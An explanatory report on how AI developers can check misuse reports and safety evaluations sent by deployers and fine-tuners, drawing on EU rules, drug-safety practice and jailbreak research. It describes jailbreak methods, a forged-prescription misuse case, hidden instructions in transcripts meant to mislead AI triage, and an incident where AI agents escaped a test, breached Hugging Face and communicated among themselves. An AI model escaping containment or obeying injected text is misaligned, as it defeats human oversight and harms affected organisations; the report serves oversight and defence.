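# How AI model developers can verify safety information from deployers and fine-tuners

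## What deployers and fine-tuners tell model developers, and why it needs checking

Several organisations usually handle a large AI model between its training and its everyday use. The developer trains the base model. A deployer uses that model in a product or service, as a bank does when it builds a customer chatbot on a model made by another company. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further on its own examples, which changes how the model behaves. Many companies both deploy and fine-tune models. Deployers and fine-tuners deal with end users every day, and they learn things about the model's safety that the developer often cannot observe directly.

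Deployers and fine-tuners mostly send developers misuse reports, evaluation results and deployment logs. A misuse report describes someone using, or trying to use, the model to do harm, such as a customer who spent a week coaxing a deployer's assistant into drafting phishing e-mails. An evaluation result is a score or finding from a test of a model, with the records behind it. For example, it might state that the model refused 188 of 200 harmful requests and include all 200 transcripts. A deployment log is a time-ordered record of a deployed model's inputs, outputs and actions, such as every message a travel-booking agent received in March and every booking it made. This report calls a deployer or fine-tuner that supplies any of these a sender.

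The developer has good reason to pool the information it receives, because a pattern that one deployer can't detect may be clear across fifty. But pooling also lets one sender's mistake distort the combined result. Suppose ten deployers each send a log of 1,000 conversations, five of them harmful. The pooled rate of harmful conversations is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. An eleventh deployer then sends 90,000 conversations after removing every harmful one. The pooled rate falls to 50 in 100,000, or 0.05%, and the developer can't tell why from the total alone.

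The running example is an invented company with twelve employees, none of whom works full time on safety assurance. It downloaded an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download), fine-tuned it for customer service in pharmacies, and now runs it on rented servers. This makes it both a fine-tuner and a deployer. Each quarter it sends the developer three misuse reports, a table of safety test results and one month of logs.

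### What the developer can already see

How much of this the developer can check depends first on where the model runs. A developer that runs the model itself can compare the sender's information with its own records of accounts, request counts, billing and safety-filter flags. If the model runs elsewhere, the developer may have almost no such records. The table shows the usual position under four arrangements. In the first, the deployer's software sends each request over the internet to the developer's servers through an API.

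| Arrangement | What the developer already holds | What it has to learn from others |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API | Accounts, billing, request counts, its own safety flags, and the requests and outputs for as long as it keeps them | Who the end users are, what the deployer's software did with an output, what harm followed |
| A cloud company's hosting | Usually totals for billing; individual requests only where its contract with the cloud company provides for them | Nearly everything about single customers and conversations, though the cloud company has records of its own |
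| The developer's fine-tuning service | The training examples, the tuned model and, while that model runs on the developer's servers, the same records as for its API | Why the fine-tuner chose those examples, and what end users do with the result |
| Downloadable weights | The base model, and perhaps a count of downloads | All requests and outputs, the changed weights, and whether anyone is running the model at all |

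Contracts can change what the developer can see. A deployer that handles medical or legal files may have negotiated for the developer to delete every request immediately, so the developer keeps little more than usage counts and invoices even when the deployer uses its API.

The pharmacy company belongs in the bottom row, the hardest case. The developer can run the base model and compare its behaviour with what the company describes, but it has no copy of the fine-tuned version unless the company sends one. If the company's logs showed 40,000 conversations in a month, the developer would have no request count of its own to check that figure against.

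### The channels in the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the formal framework for what deployers and fine-tuners tell model developers comes mostly from the AI Act, which is binding law, and a voluntary code of practice for makers of general-purpose models.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the Code of Practice sets out how they can do so. Three other articles cover reporting on high-risk AI systems. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor these systems and report risks and serious incidents to the provider, the company that put the system on the market. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authorities and investigate them.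 According to *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, in the Polish daily Gazeta Prawna, the provider generally has up to 15 days to report after learning of an incident, up to ten days after a death, and up to two days in the most urgent cases. A provider that does not yet have all the facts may file an incomplete report and add to it later.

The "provider" in these three articles is the provider of the finished high-risk system, which is often a downstream company rather than the base model's developer. For example, a hospital software firm that builds a triage tool on someone else's model is the provider of that tool. Its customers report to it, and it reports to the authorities, but the base model's developer may hear nothing unless a contract requires the firm to pass the information on.

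The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, also changed the dates. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Article 26 is in those sections, so the deployer's duty to inform the provider does not apply until those dates. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, so both articles may formally apply already. However, they have little to apply to, because the rules that determine which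 systems count as high-risk are in the postponed sections.

The areas that Legal 500 lists do not include customer service for pharmacies. Unless the invented company's assistant becomes something like a medical device, the company probably does not have to report to anyone under these articles, now or in 2028. It sends information only because a contract requires it or out of goodwill.

The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73, with a reporting template, on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to have followed. According to another firm, DLA Piper (2025), the draft aims to define the Act's vaguer terms, separate the duties of the different companies involved, and fit the new reports in with those that other EU laws require. The template is meant to ensure that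 a report contains the minimum information, but a complete report can still be wrong. None of the draft's three aims concerns how a provider should find out whether a deployer's account is true.

### The channels in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice applies directly to base-model developers that sign it, and they can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Its chairs wrote, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 developers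 would fall under it. If the pharmacy company's base model is of middling ability, the chapter does not apply to the model's developer.

Three of the chapter's measures deal with information from outside. Under Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, signatories monitor their models after release, taking into account eleven example methods. These include anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, bug bounties, privacy-protecting logging of inputs and outputs, and gathering information about breaches of the model's use restrictions. Another method instead uses text that outsiders cannot read. Signatories may monitor hidden chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models produce. A deployer may therefore report an odd output in good faith when only the developer has the text that would help explain it.

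Under Measure 9.1, signatories agree to look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also agree to make reporting easier for users, "downstream modifiers" (the Code's term for fine-tuners) and "downstream providers", who build the model into their own systems. This only requires telling these groups about direct reporting channels, if there are any.

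Measure 9.2 lists what the developer must then record and pass to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models. The list has nine items, among them:

- the dates of the incident
- the harm and the people it affected
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved and the evidence of its part in the incident
- an analysis of the root cause, with the relevant inputs and outputs.

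Only the deployer can know much of this information. Its records contain the dates, victims and chain of events, and for an open-weight model, the inputs and outputs too. Samwald and colleagues argue in their recitals for keeping such records in advance, because the information is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten before a developer hears of an incident.

### What the texts leave open

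None of these three measures explains how the developer should check what a third party sends before adding it to the rest. The closest is a sentence in Measure 9.2 under which signatories investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents. They report to the best of their knowledge and record which of the listed items are missing. This covers gaps the developer knows about, but not a deployer's log that is incomplete and appears complete.

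The same chapter does give the AI Office a way to check what developers report. Under Measure 7.3, a developer gives the office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation, and more on request, so that officials can interpret the results themselves. The drafters evidently saw that a score alone is hard to trust. The three measures on outside information don't give developers a similar right to samples from deployers or fine-tuners.

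A developer that wants to oblige licensees, downstream modifiers and downstream providers to share information about systemic risk has to write this into a contract. The recitals foresee such agreements, with protection for sensitive material, but leave the terms to the parties. The chapter is more specific about the independent evaluators to whom signatories give free access. The developer may use their results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train on their test material without permission. It also may not retaliate against them for what they find or publish, provided they follow certain rules of conduct. These measures contain no such promise for a deployer that fears losing its account if it reports misuse frankly.

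A signatory must also file its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to trigger these deadlines. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. A developer that hears of an incident from a deployer will therefore often have to pass on an account it has barely checked, and do most of its checking between the first report and the last. The reporting template that the Commission published on 4 November 2025 follows the same list of items, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

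The most prominent incident so far gives little guidance on second-hand reports. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office, and warns that the law may not oblige developers to report future incidents. OpenAI was reporting on its own models in its own test, so it did not have to rely on a customer's account of what the models had done.

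Regulators are taking more interest in what happens after release. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how analysis of real use can support monitoring under Measure 3.5, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. On 29 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, some about the monitoring of models on the market. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that such a request carries a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that copies a deployer's figures into its answer seems to take on some of that risk, so it has its own interest in checking them first.

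### What there is to check

The reliability of this information is too broad to test as a whole. It consists of four properties, and a record can have any one of them without the other three.

- Authentic: it comes from the sender and the model that it names.
- Intact: nobody has altered it since it was recorded.
- Complete: it leaves out nothing that falls within its stated scope.
- Accurate: it describes correctly what happened.

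Whether a file is complete depends on its stated scope. The pharmacy company sends one month of logs per quarter, so its September file is complete without July's logs but not without those from September's night shifts. If the company chooses the month after the quarter has ended, it can send the quietest of the three and still meet this definition, so the developer has reason to care how the scope was chosen.

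Two standard cryptographic tools help with the first two properties. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 form. The same file always gives the same string. Changing one comma gives a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches the first one's hash. If the company sends the hash of its September log on 1 October and the log itself in December, the developer can recompute the hash and see whether the file changed in between.

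A digital signature ties a file to a key holder. The company keeps one long number, its private key, secret and publishes a matching number, its public key. A program produces the signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

Both tools establish less than people tend to assume. The hash can reveal only changes made to the log after the company computed it. If an employee deletes a conversation on 30 September and hashes the file the next morning, the hash will match the altered file. The signature identifies the company's key but not the model that produced the outputs, so it establishes only half of authenticity. Neither tool can verify accuracy or reveal a conversation that the company never logged.

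Information can also go wrong through honest error, omission, self-interest or fabrication. The pharmacy company would make an honest error if it ran its safety tests on last quarter's version of the model by mistake. An omission leaves out something within the scope, as would happen if the one employee who writes up misuse went on leave in August and that month's incidents went unreported. The company would be acting out of self-interest if it counted every evasive answer as a refusal because it was worried about its licence. Fabrication is reporting events that never happened, such as by filling in a table with plausible results for tests nobody ran.

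These causes overlap (a company can omit things out of self-interest), but they are detected in different ways. Honest errors often come to light when a second person repeats the calculation. Omissions are found, if at all, by comparing the report with some other count. A self-interested company tends to decide every doubtful case in its own favor, and it can do so without making a false entry. A fabricated table may be tidier than a real one and pass every test of internal consistency, but it won't match transcripts, server bills or the developer's own records.

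How the developer should respond to wrong or missing information also depends on the cause. If the company tested the wrong model version, the test needs to be rerun, but if it invented a table, the developer has reason to recheck everything the company has sent. The developer can rarely tell the cause from the record alone. For example, a lack of misuse reports in August could mean that the employee who files them was on leave, that the company chose not to report misuse, or that there was none to report.

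## Checking misuse reports

Suppose the pharmacy company files a misuse report on 6 October. The company says that on the evening of 14 September, a user claiming to be a nurse took eleven messages to persuade its assistant to draft a letter in a doctor's name, asking a pharmacy to release a restricted painkiller early. The developer wants to know whether this happened, whether its model is prone to it, and how much harm such a letter could do. Some checks take seconds and others take days, so it makes sense to run the quick ones first.

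### Intake

The developer starts by confirming that the report comes from the company. A digital signature is strong evidence of this. A customer account with two-step login is weaker evidence, because a former employee may still have access, and an e-mail with the company's logo is hardly evidence.

A misuse report also has to contain enough information to be checked. Drug safety has a tested standard for this. Under international rules, a report of a suspected side effect is valid only if it has four elements: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected drug and an adverse event. Initials or an age can replace the patient's name. If an element is missing, safety staff ask the reporter for it.

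The equivalent minimum for a misuse report is a named contact at the company, a pseudonym for the user or session, the exact model version, what the user asked for and received, and the time of the event, without which the developer can't look anything up. This minimum screens out vague reports like "a customer tried to abuse the bot last month", but it doesn't screen out false ones.

Drug safety staff also measure how much a valid report contains. The World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala developed a score for this called vigiGrade. It covers ten items, which *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided* lists: the type of report, the country, the kind of reporter, the patient's age and sex, the reason for the treatment, the dose, the time between taking the drug and the reaction, the outcome, and a free-text account. The score is a product:

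C = (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − P₁₀)

Each P is zero if the item is present. If it is missing, P is 0.5 for the time to the reaction, 0.3 for age, sex, outcome or reason for treatment, and 0.1 for any of the other five items, according to *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions*. A report with nothing filled in therefore scores 0.5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.07. A report is well documented if it scores above 0.8, according to *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases*. A report missing only two of the items with a P of 0.1 still meets that standard (0.81), but one missing three of them (0.73) or any item with a higher P (0.7 at best) does not.

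Most adverse drug reaction reports are incomplete. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* cites an analysis of 3.3 million reports from 2007 to 2012, of which only 13% scored above 0.8 for completeness. Among the South African reports from 2017, 11.3% scored above 0.8, and the mean score was 0.456. Drug safety has trained reporters and decades of practice, so a developer should expect many gaps in misuse reports from a small company.

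A developer could build a similar score for misuse reports. It might halve the score if the time is missing, take off 30% each for the model version, the user's messages, the model's replies and the sampling settings (which control how much the model's replies vary), and take off 10% for lesser items. The pharmacy company's report has everything except the settings, so it would score 0.7. These weights are invented, and a developer would have to find out whether high-scoring reports really are more reliable. It would also have to design its report form first, with fields for all these items. The *Comparison* couldn't calculate vigiGrade because its databases lacked essential fields.

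vigiGrade measures completeness only by whether the reporter filled in the fields, so a fabricated report can get the maximum score of 1. This is a much narrower sense of completeness than the one defined earlier.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues have proposed a standard template for reporting flaws in AI models, described in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). The template borrows fields from software security that help the recipient reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. The proposal also includes legal protection for good-faith reporters and a "Disclosure Coordination Center", a clearing house that would track known flaws and developers' responses. A shared centre makes sense because a flaw in one model often appears in others with similar training data or design. The template is meant for outsiders who find a flaw in someone else's model, whereas a deployer reporting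 misuse also has to describe what it knows about the person behind the requests.

### Finding duplicates

The developer may already have a report of the same event. The company's support desk might have sent one version and its technical lead another, or the pharmacy that received the letter might have complained separately. If the developer pools both reports without matching them, it will count one event twice.

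The developer can easily find exact copies of a report by comparing hashes. To find other duplicates, it can use probabilistic record linkage, a standard method for matching records across databases that share no common identifier. The developer compares two reports field by field and estimates, for each field, how much more likely agreement is if the reports describe the same event than if they describe different ones.

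Suppose the developer received 1,000 reports in a 30-day month. They form 499,500 possible pairs, and if 50 of those are true duplicates, the odds that any one pair is a duplicate are about 1 to 10,000. If two reports give the same hour, the odds rise 648-fold, because perhaps 90% of true duplicates match on the hour, compared with about one in 720 unrelated pairs. A matching country (95% of duplicates against 30% of unrelated pairs) raises the odds about threefold, and a matching model version (95% against 50%) raises them about twofold. The probability that the two reports describe one event is now about 28%, which is too low to merge them. If both also quote the same unusual opening sentence, and we assume that half of true duplicates do this but only one in 10,000 unrelated pairs does, the odds become roughly 2,000 to 1 in favour of a duplicate.

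Multiplying like this assumes the fields are independent, but in misuse reports they often aren't. When someone posts a successful prompt on a forum, dozens of users may try it on the same evening. Those attempts are separate events, and merging them would hide an attack that is spreading. A person should therefore review pairs that score high because of a shared prompt.

Near-identical wording has also become weaker evidence that two reports share an author. Outsiders send reports of security flaws to the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data. Curl's founder, Stenberg (2026), wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost all of these reporters now use AI tools, and that the project easily gets very detailed duplicates as a result. Two deployers that use the same AI tool to write up incidents may likewise send reports that look copied.

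The developer should link duplicate reports and keep both texts, because the second often adds information. In American aviation, for example, air traffic staff filed 7% of all reports of aircraft hitting wildlife and supplied extra information on another 7% that also came from other sources (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*).

### Matching the report with the developer's own records

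If the pharmacy company used the developer's API, the developer could check the report quickly. The developer's server gives each request a unique identifier, stores it, and returns it with the reply. If the company includes the identifier in its report, the developer can look up the request and check that it came from the company's account, that the times agree, and that the stored text matches the report's.

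A company that wanted to invent an incident couldn't easily guess a valid request identifier, but it could take one from its own harmless requests and attach it to a made-up conversation. The developer could detect this only by comparing the reported text with its own record of the request. If the developer deletes requests immediately under its contract, it can't compare the texts, and a matching identifier shows only that the company sent some request at that time.

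A mismatch between a misuse report and the developer's records can have many innocent explanations. The dates may differ because of time zones: 00:30 on 15 September in Warsaw is still 14 September in Coordinated Universal Time, which most servers use. Someone may have mistyped a character, or the developer's copy may have expired. The developer should therefore ask the company about a mismatch before treating it as a contradiction. Even a match doesn't show who was typing or what happened to the reply afterwards.

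Because the pharmacy company runs the model itself, the developer has no identifiers to look up. The developer can check a few related facts, such as whether the named base version was available on 14 September, but it has only the company's account of the conversation.

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 shows how this kind of matching can work when two organisations each hold part of the records. Hugging Face was the victim, not a deployer of the models concerned. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from traces on its own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). These showed that an autonomous agent had broken in through a malicious dataset and moved through the company's internal systems, but not which model was behind the agent. OpenAI held the records of its own cybersecurity tests and made the identification.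 Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI named its models five days later, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts.

Identifying the company took five days from the disclosure, but the full published account took almost six weeks. In July, OpenAI attributed the breach to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. In late August, it wrote that an internal research model had mainly driven the breach, and that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, had helped validate OpenAI's understanding of what had happened.

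OpenAI had the records but missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's own technical report. That report describes agents using an internal software store to communicate with one another as early as May. So a developer with good logs may still learn of a problem only when an outside report prompts it to look.

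This case was also favourable for checking, because Hugging Face had skilled security staff and thousands of events to work from, and the models ran on OpenAI's side. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that lawmakers require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source and specify which data developers must preserve. Both measures would help developers check misuse reports, but neither would give the pharmacy company's developer a record of the conversation on 14 September.

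### Trying to reproduce the behaviour

The developer can still test whether the model behaves as the report describes by running the named version with the same system prompt and earlier messages. If the model produces the letter, that confirms the behaviour, but a refusal is only weak evidence against the report.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If the model gives the harmful answer with probability p on each try, the developer has a 1 − p chance of not seeing it on any one try. If the tries are independent, the developer has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of missing the behaviour on all n tries, even though the model is capable of it.

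If a reported behaviour appears in 2% of tries, a developer who makes fifty tries has a 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes at least log 0.05 ÷ log 0.98 = 148.3 tries, so the developer needs 149. When the behaviour is rare, 3 divided by its rate gives approximately the number of tries needed for a 5% chance of missing it.

| Rate of the behaviour | Chance of missing it in 10 tries | Chance of missing it in 50 tries | Tries needed for 95% confidence |
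|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 2,995 |

If the pharmacy assistant handled 40,000 similar conversations a month, a behaviour with a rate of 0.1%, as in the bottom row, would occur about 40 times. The company could honestly report it repeatedly, while the developer, with fifty tries per report, would nearly always find nothing.

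*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in an experiment with Llama 2, a small open-weight model from 2023. The researchers gave it 50 harmful requests in plain wording, without any tricks. With one answer per request, none of the 50 succeeded. They then asked for 100 answers to each request at a common default setting, and half of the requests produced at least one harmful answer, according to an AI judge. The researchers' own reading put the share at about 42%, though they call that figure informal. Some of the apparent successes may be incoherent text that the judge accepted.

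A failed reproduction should lower the developer's confidence in a report, but it doesn't refute the report. Suppose the developer thinks a report is 80% likely to be true and that, if it is, each attempt to reproduce it has a 2% chance of success. Fifty failed attempts would lower the 80% to about 59%, and 149 would lower it to about 16%. The drop would be much smaller if the success rate could be much lower than 2%.

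The formula also works only if the developer tests the same setup as the company's. If the developer leaves out the company's standing instructions, or tests the base model when fine-tuning caused the problem, the rate in its setup may be zero, in which case even 10,000 tries won't reproduce the problem. Repeating a test with randomness switched off doesn't help either, because it mostly produces the same answer. The pharmacy company could fix the mismatch in setups by lending the developer its tuned weights or giving it access to a test copy of the assistant.

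Suppose the company does neither, and the developer tries the base model with the company's instructions. The first 50 tries produce nothing, but after 200 the developer has four letters. This shows that the base model can do what the report describes, but not that a user made it do so on 14 September, since an employee who wanted to invent an incident could have found the same prompt.

Running hundreds of tries is easy, but somebody has to read the answers. If the developer uses an automated grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 149 harmless answers is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁹, or about 78%. A person should therefore read every answer the grader flags before the developer counts the behaviour as reproduced.

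### Grading the harm

A model can answer a harmful request without giving any useful help. This problem appeared early in research on jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Many papers claimed success rates near 100%, but these earlier evaluations often counted any answer without a refusal as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat one result, in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic reportedly jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. They got mostly vague or incoherent answers.

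They proposed a score that also measures usefulness. An AI grader decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. The two ratings are then converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If the forged letter is rated 4 for specific and 5 for convincing, the ratings become 0.75 and 1, and the score is 0.875. A rambling answer with the lowest ratings gets 0, the same as a refusal.

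To test the score, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers and took the median rating for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching the answers for refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, while their own method was off by only 0.01. They found that one reason for the gap was that techniques that broke down a model's refusals also tended to lower the quality of its answers. But some techniques worked very well, and an attacker who could pick the best one for each request would nearly always have got a full score, so the overstated claims did not prove that the models were safe.

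Later work found that measured success rates still depend heavily on the grader. Nguyen and colleagues tested translation attacks on three small models and measured a 96.0% success rate when they searched for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when they used an AI judge that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. Of 50 answers they examined from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Graders can also undercount successes. For an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, a purpose-trained classifier found no successes, while the AI judge found 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues hadn't validated their judge against independent human labels, so their results are stronger evidence that graders disagree than that either one is right. A deployer that reports "the model complied" should at least say how it decided that, and preferably attach the answer.

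Even a good usefulness score doesn't measure harm. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a full score on their test is weak evidence of added danger. The developer also has to ask what the user could do with the answer that they couldn't do before. The forged letter scores 0.875, but it probably enabled little harm, because anyone can write a letter and a careful pharmacist would phone the surgery before releasing a restricted painkiller. The harm would be higher if the assistant had also supplied a real doctor's registration number, or if the user had asked for five hundred such letters.

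The deployer often knows more than the developer about how serious misuse was in its setting. Curl's maintainers have a similar problem when they assess security reports. They first decide whether a report describes a security problem, then grade it low, medium, high or critical. Stenberg (2026) explains in *a CVE dispute* that they can't take account of how people use curl because they don't know how people use it. Affected users may well rate the same problem differently. A developer could record both its own grade for what the model did and the deployer's grade for what that meant in the deployer's setting.

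### Giving the report a verification status

The developer can now decide how much to believe the report. Using four labels helps, because a yes or no would leave out most of what the developer has learned.

| Status | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The developer's own evidence establishes every essential claim | The request identifier, account, time and text all match the API records |
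| Consistent but unconfirmed | At least one check against something the sender doesn't control supports the report, and nothing contradicts it | The model produces the described output, but the developer has no record of the conversation |
| Contradicted | Reliable evidence conflicts with an essential claim, and the sender can't explain it | The report names a model version that came out a week after the event |
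| Uncheckable | The developer has nothing independent that supports or contradicts the report | A user misused a fine-tuned model that the developer can't obtain, and the base model doesn't reproduce the behaviour |

The developer should label each main claim before it labels the whole report. For the pharmacy company's report, the signature confirms who sent it. The four letters in 200 tries support the claim about the model's behaviour, but that claim stays unconfirmed because they came from the base model. The claim that a user did this on 14 September is uncheckable. The report as a whole is consistent but unconfirmed. If the company later lends its tuned weights and they also produce the letter, the developer can confirm the behaviour, but it still can't confirm that a user did this on that date.

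Being uncheckable doesn't make a report suspicious. Reports from companies that run downloaded weights will often be labeled uncheckable simply because of where the model runs. If the developer held that label against these companies, they would have a reason to stop reporting, and missing reports are much harder to deal with than ones that can't be confirmed.

The status is also separate from the grade of harm. A report of an attack on a hospital may need action within the hour even if the developer can't confirm any of it yet. The status should include a date and a reason, so that colleagues can revise it when new evidence arrives. Curl's maintainers want something similar from a reporting system. In *The pressure* and earlier posts, Stenberg asks for closed reports to be clearly marked as valid or invalid, and for tags that allow statistics later.

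### What this work costs

The best figures on the burden of such checks come from software security, again from curl. It began paying rewards for reports of security flaws in 2019, and by mid-2025 it had paid a little over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, the share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% in earlier years to about 5% in the first half of 2025. About 20% of the reports in those six months were what he calls AI slop, meaning plausible text from an AI tool about a flaw that doesn't exist.

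Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. With 5% of reports genuine, the team had to read twenty to find one real vulnerability, which took 30 to 240 hours, most of it spent on false reports. At 15%, it would have needed about seven reports and 10 to 80 hours.

LWN reports that Stenberg tried several remedies at intake. He asked reporters to say whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards. Other open-source projects that paid rewards hadn't seen the same rise in reports, so rewards can't fully explain it, though Stenberg suspects they were a large part of the cause.

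Better reports may not solve the problem. By April 2026 the slop had practically gone, and the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15 to 16%. But by May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If each report still takes as long to check as before, seven a week take between 10 and 84 hours. The maintainers stopped accepting reports for all of July to recover. In October they were about to publish fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in a single release (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

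A developer that signed the EU's Code of Practice can't stop accepting reports for a month without risking missing the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. But it has some advantages over curl, because most of its reports come from customers under contract, who can't simply return under a new name and usually aren't paid per report. A contract can also create bad incentives, though. If it requires the pharmacy company to send three misuse reports a quarter, the company will send three even when only one is worth sending.

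### Whether AI can do the sorting

Developers could have an AI model read the reports first. No trial seems to have compared AI and human triage of misuse reports from deployers, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Grading a single answer against clear written rules seems to work. The StrongREJECT grader, an AI model, came close to human ratings and could score a dozen jailbreak techniques on 313 questions each for less than a dollar.

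Deciding whether a report describes a real security problem looks harder. Stenberg (2026) describes an AI tool that scanned curl's code and reported 45 security findings. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining finding was backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it warned of. The tool was therefore good at finding bugs but poor at judging whether they mattered for security. It was looking for flaws rather than sorting other people's reports, but a triage model has to make the same judgement.

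Misuse reports may also mislead the model that sorts them, because they contain prompts that have already misled one model. A transcript could include a hidden instruction to mark the report as harmless.

A developer can test AI triage on its own past reports that people have already judged, as long as the model doesn't see their verdicts. The most important result is the share of genuine reports that the model rejects. Suppose 150 of 1,000 reports are genuine, and the model rejects 80% of the false ones but also 10% of the genuine ones. Staff then have to read 305 reports instead of 1,000. If each report takes as much staff time as it does at curl, this saves at least 1,000 hours. But it also loses 15 genuine reports, which may include the most serious one of the year.

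Those 15 are hard to find afterwards, since they make up only about 2% of the 695 rejected reports. If staff reread 50 of the rejected reports at random, the chance that they find none of the 15 is about one in three. It is safer to let the model rank reports by urgency and suggest duplicates, and to leave rejection to a person.

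## Checking evaluation results

The pharmacy company reports in its quarterly table that its assistant refused 97% of 500 harmful requests. Thousands of results from the developer's pre-release tests of the base model would be little help in checking this figure, because fine-tuning changes how often a model refuses, even when all the training examples are harmless.

### Why the base model's results don't carry over

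*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes an experiment with material much like the pharmacy company's. Researchers trained several models on 5,000 pairs of real customer-support messages about bookings. On a standard set of harmful requests, the average share of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to below 10%. The damage was worst when the training messages contained personal data, as a pharmacy's chats usually would.

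How much fine-tuning changes a model's refusal rate is hard to predict. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on up to five kinds of harmless material and averaged their refusal rates over seven tests. Fifteen of the 16 resulting versions refused less often than the models they came from. Training on computer code lowered one model's average refusal rate by 0.3 percentage points and another's by 64.5, while training on mathematics never lowered it by more than 5.6. The researchers work for the company Lexsi Labs, whose repair software the paper presents, and they ran each comparison once, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the wide variation in results.

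A general safety test can also miss the damage that matters most. In one case study, Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate fell only from 91.5% to 87.5% on a general test, but from 8.3% to zero on hostile prompts about fair lending. On those prompts, the share of answers that justified a decision by sex, religion or a similar attribute rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A pharmacy assistant, for example, therefore needs tests about forged prescriptions and restricted painkillers as well as general ones.

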